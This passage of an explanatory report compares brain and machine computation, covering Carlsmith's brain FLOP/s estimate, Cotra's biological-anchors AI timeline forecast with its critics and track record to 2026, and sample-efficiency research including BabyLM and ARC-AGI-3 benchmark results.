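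None of these figures is a firm ceiling on the computation needed to match a brain, because the brain doesn't have to erase bits the way a chip does. In principle, a physical system can carry out a very long calculation while erasing almost nothing, and an ordinary computer might need many FLOP for every bit that the system erases. The method therefore also relies on the assumption that imitating the brain takes at most one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

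Several of the experts were confident that it takes far fewer. One reason is that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as thermodynamics requires, according to an estimate by Laughlin and colleagues (1998). Carlsmith finds this kind of argument fairly persuasive, but it depends more on what we know about cells than on Landauer's principle.

The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Computer scientists measure this in traversed edges per second, or TEPS, the number of links a machine follows each second through a large random network. AI Impacts treated each spike that reaches a synapse as one followed link and estimated that the brain has a speed of 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17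 FLOP/s.

That assumption is doubtful, since the ratio reflects how engineers chose to build eight machines. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, compared the brain's communication capacity with that of a single V100 and found the brain's similar or lower, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two versions of the method therefore differ by a factor of at least 100. AI Impacts' figure and the mechanistic estimate also both start from a count of spikes at synapses, so an error in that count would skew both in the same direction.

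### The conclusion and what has changed since

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He chose these probabilities by judgement after weighing the four methods, not by using a formula. The chance that more than 10^15 is needed could still be nearly 50%. His central figure is ten times Moravec's and a twentieth of Kurzweil's 1999 figure.

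In 2020, ten V100 chips, which together cost about $100,000, had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, exceeded the top of the mechanistic range. If the estimate is right, a lack of raw speed no longer kept machines from matching people. But the estimate, like Moravec's, leaves out the computation needed to train the software.

Later work has weakened the best argument for the highest figures. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) imitated the same simulated pyramidal cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with millions in the seven-layer network. If the computation shrinks in proportion, the total for the brain falls from 2 × 10^21 to roughly 10^18 FLOP/s. This makes 10^21 look less likely, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10^13 and 10^17, because the new model still imitates a simulation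 and nobody knows how much of the simulation's detail the brain uses.

More recent projections of AI's growth have not narrowed the range either. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. One of his two approaches starts from the total capacity of AI chips, so he has to assume how much computation each system uses. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s, with a 95% interval covering several orders of magnitude. He defines these systems by visible traits and doesn't require them to match a human brain, so his forecast can't be used to test Carlsmith's estimate.

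The remaining uncertainty makes an enormous difference to any comparison between computers and people. The largest AI data centre in 2026 has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Leaving aside memory and software, it could run this many brains:

| FLOP/s needed for one brain | Brains the data centre could run |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 150 million |
| 10^15 | 1.5 million |
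| 10^21 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 100 million. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would take 53 years to grow that much.

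## A forecast built on biology, its critics and its record, 2020 to 2026

Carlsmith's estimate left out the work of producing software, and machine learning offers a way to include it. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report explains that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. An analyst who can estimate the training compute can then ask when somebody will be able to afford it.

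Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, which means AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had in mind a single trained model whose copies could together raise economic growth about tenfold, from 3% a year to 30%. For each future year, she compared two quantities:

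compute required = compute required with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic progress since then

compute affordable = FLOP per dollar × dollars a developer would spend on one training run

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, so Cotra used a probability distribution over the possible amounts. The probability that someone could train such a model by a given year is the share of the distribution that covers amounts affordable by then.

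Epoch AI's visual summary lists her other assumptions. The compute required halves every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

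### Six biological anchors

For the compute required, Cotra turned to the one known example of general intelligence. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, that serves as a starting point for guessing how much training compute a model needs. She used six and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right:

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
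|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation done by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same computing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
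| Neural network, long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and some of its medians differ too.)

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to the peak of their productivity. At Carlsmith's central figure, the brain's computation over that time is

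10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge and partly because manufactured things tend to cost far more to produce than their natural counterparts. She also argued that if such small runs were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. So she ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, AlphaStar's training compute, and lowered the probability of anything between that and 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

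For evolution, she multiplied the number of animals alive at any moment by the computation each one does and by the time since neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The average animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses. Leaving out larger animals makes little difference. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 for the worms, and for nearly all of history there were few people or none. Before her adjustments, the two estimates of how much computation "trained" the human brain differ by a factor of 10^17.

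The genome anchor rests on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of whole brains, and that engineers might do the same. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design a network with so few parameters, since it would need more than a million times as many operations per parameter as existing networks. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so she calculated that if this shortcut worked, a few million dollars would have paid for a model that could learn new video games as quickly as a person does, but nobody had built one.

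### Effective horizon length

The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight and drive the result. They don't count any computation that happened in the past. They estimate what it would cost to train an ordinary network about as powerful as a brain:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. Cotra assumed that the model would need 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because she expected engineered designs to be less efficient than natural ones. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as a brain has synapses. She estimated that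 training it would take about 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8 data points, based on how data needs had grown with model size in earlier research.

The middle factor is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is about a second. For a model that handles customer-service calls, it might be a few minutes, the length of a call. For a model meant to master a new profession, it might be months, because developers would have to let it study that long before they could tell whether it had become better at learning.

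Cotra's example of a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does shows how this affects the cost. She supposed that it takes an hour of play to judge how well the model learns. For the model itself, she assumed a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. By her formula it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points:

10^11 × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10^10) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

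That would have cost $200 million in 2020. With feedback every second instead of every hour, the same model would have cost about $60,000.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude. Her case for long horizons starts from people's ability to learn efficiently, which natural selection probably improved over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If developers also have to select for this ability, they may need similarly long trials.

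She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth without waiting to see whether the teeth last. Long pieces of reasoning consist of short steps, which a model can practise separately. OpenAI's Dota program used a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It still beat human players because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

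Real training would mix long and short horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### A median of 2052

A rough calculation for 2050 combines these assumptions. Cotra assumed that a well-run project in 2020 got about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By 2050, after the price of compute has halved 12 times, a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling of 1% of US GDP, or about $500 billion if the economy grows by 3% a year, which pays for a run of 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If better algorithms have cut the compute required a thousandfold, that run is equivalent to one of 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is more than the medians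 of the four anchors that require the least compute, which together have 65% of the weight, but far less than the medians of the other two.

The full calculation uses the whole of a wide distribution, not only its median, and gives a lower probability of TAI before 2050, about 47%. It gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of TAI arriving very early, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay it. She also thought it understated the chance later in the century, because researchers would by then have found other routes to TAI.

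When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called its numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs widely. The report still became the standard starting point for arguments about AI timelines. One early reviewer compared it to a climate model, because it breaks the question into causes that people can study separately. For example, a reader who thinks data will be the bottleneck can raise the requirement and run the model again. Karnofsky summarised the method for a wider audience in *Forecasting transformative AI*, though he considered its complexity a reason to trust it less.

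### Are brains any guide to machines?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. In the essay, a series of imaginary conversations beginning with one with Moravec in 1988, he argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can easily be read off a graph. He wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the third, and that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast.

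He thought a brain's FLOP/s didn't help with the third because brains and computers use computation so differently. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so a brain can recognise something at a glance in at most about 100 consecutive steps. It makes up for this by doing very many things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another and can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't in general speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before. He also pointed to the brain's noise and wasted energy, which Carlsmith had discussed too. He concluded that someone who understood intelligence well could build a mind with much less computation than a brain uses, while someone who didn't might need far more.

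Cotra's forecast includes each of Yudkowsky's three factors and doesn't assume that a machine would need the same amount of computation as a brain. She represents her uncertainty about the third factor with a distribution that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude, and the disagreement is over whether that distribution is in the right place. Her evidence is thin. She noted that by her reckoning the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong, but nobody has a scale for comparing a language model with a bee. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the brain's computing power can't fix the date of TAI to within a decade or two, but not that the figure is useless, since the brain is a physical system that does the job with that much computation.

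Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date of TAI. He argued that training one gigantic model with known methods is about the least clever route to TAI, so the year in which it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, and any better idea would bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point that a good designer could manage with less computing power is no objection, since it only means that TAI could come sooner.

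His other point, that people with poor methods might need more computation than any anchor suggests, would invalidate an upper limit if true. Cotra put the chance of this at only about 10%, because machine learning already seemed far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar learned to play a complicated strategy game very well, and its entire training run used less computation than her estimate for one second of evolution.

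### Evolution's environment and its luck

The evolution anchor has little effect on the median date, but the upper limit depends on it. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), an essay on the website of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, accepts her count of the computation done in animals' brains but objects that she counts nothing else. Animals evolved by surviving in an environment, so anyone who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have to simulate that environment too.

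Cotra expected running a model's environment to take much less computation than running the model. This is true of a chatbot, whose environment is mostly stored text, but not of simulated worms. She allowed each worm's brain 10^4 FLOP/s. The processor in a 1970s Atari games console ran at about 10^6 cycles a second, so even a world as crude as an Atari game could take more computation than the brain of a worm living in it. A realistic patch of soil, with food, predators and chemistry, would take far more.

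The reply is that engineers wouldn't copy nature so faithfully. Cotra pointed out that natural populations grow as large as their food supply permits, far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival in nature also depends on luck, whereas an artificial test could select for intelligence directly. She thought these differences could save a lot of computation but left the median at 10^41, partly to allow for computing needs she might have missed. Nobody has estimated the savings or the computation needed for the environment well enough to say which is larger.

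Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a different problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Evolution's success on Earth may make intelligence seem easier to produce by blind search than it is, because only intelligent beings can ask the question, and they will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Suppose it succeeds on only one planet in a million. We would still see it succeed on ours, but repeating the search on a computer would take a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP.

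The intelligence of crows and octopuses partly answers this problem. Their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and our existence doesn't depend on theirs, so their intelligence is evidence that at least some of the steps are not rare accidents. It isn't evidence about the steps that only humans took, such as language. The neural network anchors avoid most of the problem because they don't rely on repeating evolution's search, although Cotra did use evolution to argue for long horizons.

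### Dependence on cheaper chips

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the other half of the calculation. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), nostalgebraist argued that the biology hardly matters, because the forecast is a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually be cheap enough for anything, even rerunning evolution.

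The rough calculation for 2050 depends heavily on the price of computing. If a dollar still bought only 10^17 FLOP then, $500 billion would buy a run worth 5 × 10^31 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That run would exceed the medians of only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have 25% of the weight, compared with 65% for the anchors exceeded in the rough calculation.

But every forecast rests on assumptions, and Cotra stated this one openly. She did not assume that prices would fall forever, either, since a millionfold fall takes about 50 years at her rate. Alexander replies that continued price falls are one of many background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating what follows from them. He also thinks that AI is now on course to reach human level before Moore's law fails. Nostalgebraist had also complained briefly that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic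 progress on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to matter more than Moore's law.

### How the assumptions fared

Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, two years after the report. Alexander guesses that it is even earlier now.

Some of Cotra's assumptions looked too bold for a while. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted some of the same quantities. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while she had assumed $1 billion for 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a 2023 analysis by the tournament's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, found that $35 million was already too low, although Cotra's figure was still far above any actual run. Both forecasts of FLOP per dollar had also proved wrong, but Cotra's was closer.

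In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with newer data from Epoch AI and with companies' plans for the next few years. He was grading a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, but most of his criticisms apply to both. Alexander reports his figures for yearly growth:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Crox, from newer data |
|---|---|---|
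| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 in the first row is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Over five years, growth of 3.6× a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, while 10.7× a year multiplies it by about 140,000. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the error. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and price-performance, but they assumed that training runs would not get longer, which explains part of the gap in training compute.

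Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress for two reasons. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year, which reflects progress towards an easy target. She then lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers make unusually fast progress on narrow tests they can optimise for directly, and that nobody could yet do this for a transformative model. Her argument was sensible, but it moved her estimate further from the later figures. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

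The correction is less certain than it looks in the table, because estimates of algorithmic progress have wide error ranges. If progress was 1.5× a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' later range, Cotra's 1.3× was only slightly too slow. It was probably much too slow, since most of the range is far above 1.3×, but nobody has measured the error precisely.

Growth this fast makes the forecast date much earlier. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10^34, 10^11 times as much. If effective compute grows 10.7× a year, it increases by that factor in about 11 years, by 2031. At 3.6× a year, it takes about 20 years. Cotra's date was later than these rates imply because her growth rates fell once spending and algorithms approached their limits. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

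### Alexander's verdict

Alexander reviewed the report and the dispute with Yudkowsky in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In February 2026 he judged that Cotra had got most of the difficult parts right. She expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs and foresaw the boom in data centres, and progress proved smooth enough to measure in effective compute. He thinks one badly estimated number made her conclusion wrong.

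Alexander found that the strangest parts of the model mattered least, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. He also thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to distrust the measurements but right to expect AI before 2050. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander thinks new methods haven't been needed, because existing ones improved faster than Cotra expected.

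The report was also too confident. It gave TAI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, a date that many people in the field now take seriously. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had identified some years earlier, is that Cotra used a distribution for the compute required but only single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. A range of rates would have given early dates more probability and shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

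Alexander's weakest argument is that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having reached human level. He is referring to the length of the tasks a model can complete, but Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. Developers train language models largely to predict the next token, which has a horizon of about a second. If such models can complete tasks that take hours, that looks more like evidence for short horizons, although developers now also train models on longer tasks with reinforcement learning.

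His broader claim, that the model would have been right with better inputs, can't be tested yet. Crox corrected the growth rates but couldn't check the compute required, because people don't agree that any existing system has reached human level. Alexander says the corrected date of 2030 matches "the current vibes", but this shows only that the date fits opinion in 2026, which may be wrong. It is also easier to find the faulty number once people are already discussing earlier dates.

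The evidence so far bears mainly on the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors. After five years of algorithmic progress at 3.0× a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times the anchor's median and about 100,000 times the computation that a brain does in 32 years. Economic growth has not risen tenfold, so the lifetime anchor looks less likely than it did in 2020, though its distribution has a long upper tail. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7× a year, the largest runs will pass the median of the short-horizon anchor in about 2027 and that of the medium-horizon anchor in late 2030.

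## How much experience and energy brains and machines need to learn, 2021 to 2026

The largest training runs use far more computation, text and energy than a brain does while it grows up. Much of the difference lies in sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Researchers have tried to find out how much of the human advantage machines can match, for instance by training language models on no more words than a child hears.

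### A childhood beside a training run

The gap between brains and training runs is smallest in computation. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. Training Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much. This ratio is as uncertain as the figure for the brain, and Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put it anywhere from 50,000 down to 5.

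Words are easier to count. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month. He added two or three books a week for a keen reader, which gives roughly:

10^6 words × 12 months × 20 years ≈ 2.4 × 10^8 words heard by age 20

2.5 books × 10^5 words × 52 weeks × 15 years ≈ 2 × 10^8 words read by age 20

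The total is about 4 × 10^8 words. Trinity Large's training corpus has 17 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 1.3 × 10^13 words, or some 32,000 times as many. The gap is wider for young children. A five-year-old has heard at most 60 million words. One who grows up in a home with little talk may have heard only 6 million, but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

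The word counts make models look somewhat worse than they are. A large corpus covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and no 20-year-old knows all of that. Frank also points out that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks and a lot of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because human adults pass most of the tests that models pass, after encountering a tiny fraction as many words.

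For energy, a brain runs on about 20 watts:

0.02 kW × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kWh

xAI has not published a comparable figure for Grok 4, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that it trained on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilization. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the servers and cooling roughly double that.

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds ≈ 350 million chip-hours

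350 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 490 million kWh

This could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which matters little for a ratio of 140,000. Unlike the comparison of computation, the ratio doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. If the brain does perform 10^15 FLOP/s, the ratio is the product of two differences. The run did about 800 times as much computation as a brain does in 20 years, and each operation took about 175 times as much energy.

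| | One person | One training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^24 FLOP by age 32 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 500 |
| Language | 4 × 10^8 words by age 20 | 1.3 × 10^13 words (Trinity Large) | 32,000 |
| Energy | 3,500 kWh by age 20 | about 490 million kWh (Grok 4) | 140,000 |

### Learning language from a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on a realistic number of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest's two main tracks, which allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words. By Frank's upper estimate, a child hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years.

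The contest limits data much more strictly than computation. Models may go through the text up to ten times, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), but there is no limit on FLOP. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

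Entrants have made the most progress by changing the task the model trains on. An ordinary language model predicts the next word, while a "masked" model guesses hidden words from the text on both sides. In 2025, a masked model won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track by changing which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with next-word prediction. On some of the contest's tests, the best entries of 2023 had already beaten a model trained on trillions of words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for 2026, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate Chinese-only contest.

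These results show that models can learn grammar from much less text than developers normally use, but not that the whole gap has closed. A model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without being able to reason about a new game. High scores on BLiMP therefore don't contradict Frank's 2023 claim that models trained on human amounts of language could at best produce incoherent text and could not learn a new task from examples in their input.

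Vong and colleagues (2024), at New York University, used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. The team paired frames from the video with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment, and trained a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They then tested the model by giving it a written word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of objects on a plain background, which looked quite different from the child's home, it was right only about 35% of the time.

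Scientific American concluded from this work that the right type of data could dramatically narrow the gap between machines and people. The experiment shows that a general learning method can connect words to objects with very little data and no built-in knowledge of language. But the main test covered only 22 words, nearly all names of visible things, and a two-year-old can also put words together and answer questions.

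### Scarce data and ample compute

A child learns from few words but does a great deal of computation for each one. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 years and encounters 4 × 10^8 words does about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP per word. Training GPT-3 took about 10^12 FLOP per token, less than a thousandth as much. The comparison is loose because most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language. Still, it raises the question of whether models could also learn from less data if they did more computation on it.

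Developers also have a practical reason to ask this, because the compute used for training grows 4× a year while the text on the web grows by only 3%, according to estimates cited by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a teenager has heard, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute.

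The obvious approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. This worked only up to a point, after which the models overfitted, meaning that they memorised the training text and predicted new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With N in billions of parameters, the loss then followed

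L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Even an infinitely large model trained this way would have a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues got a lower loss by averaging the predictions of several 300-million-parameter models, each trained from a different random start and with the text in a different order. Three models were enough to get below 3.43. This may work because text contains many clues to the next word, and each model picks up only some of them.

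When the team increased both the size of the models and the number averaged, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with infinite compute. This figure comes from extending fitted curves to infinity, so it is less certain than the team's measured results. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so most of the gain is available without running all eight. In further training on mathematical text, averaged models trained several times over on 4 billion tokens did better than a standard run on all 73 billion.

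A fivefold saving is large for a few changes to a training method, but closing a 32,000-fold gap would take more than six independent improvements of that size. The experiments also measured loss on ordinary web text at a small scale, and nobody knows whether a model trained with unlimited compute on only as much text as a person reads would reason like a person.

Machines did catch up in video games. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or more than 900 hours of play. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, came close to DQN's results with 400,000 frames, just under two hours. It learns to predict how the game will respond to each move and uses those predictions to search ahead, so it does much of its practice without playing. Across 26 games, its median score was 109% of that of a human tester who had also practised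 each game for about two hours.

In 2023 a program called BBF matched human scores on the same games without searching ahead, mainly by using a larger network and reusing its experience more. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the original EfficientZero method to simulated robots. Machines with no prior knowledge of a game can therefore learn it about as fast as a person, but they start afresh with each game and receive a score that measures how well they are doing.

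### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares, with no score or instructions. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

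The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public and paid them a bonus for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

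level score = (actions by the median successful person ÷ actions by the model)²

If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, it gets 1% for that level. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first three, with twice as many actions as people, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15, or 10%. Using fewer actions than people on one level earns a small bonus, but it can't make up for levels that the model never finishes. The model can do any amount of computation between actions without affecting its score, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience of a game the model needs, but not how much computation.

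When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At that time the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The revised paper of April uses the median of those who finished and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score without provider-specific settings |
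|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last score is less certain because it comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site.

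GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games in the same month. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes down and discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning and to summarise long conversations instead of cutting them off. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

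Comparing 99.9% with the earlier scores in the table would therefore mix the effects of better memory and a better model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With similar memory features, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test. The two Sol scores may cover different games, since 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling. The mistake is easy to repeat because ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from both harnesses in one column without labels.

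The adapter score may be more relevant for a comparison with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and the Standard harness takes most of that memory away from a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers but rules out software made for the test. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it was wrong to expect that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines.

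People are still much cheaper than Astra. Its run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The energy a tester's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

A more serious doubt is that the models may have practised on similar games beforehand. Developers have known the format since before the launch and could train models on thousands of such games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, partly because Gemini 3 used their standard numbering of colours when nobody had mentioned it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden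 rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. This suggests that some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice with the genre. Many human testers must have played video games too, but far fewer than a model could be trained on.

### Why people need less

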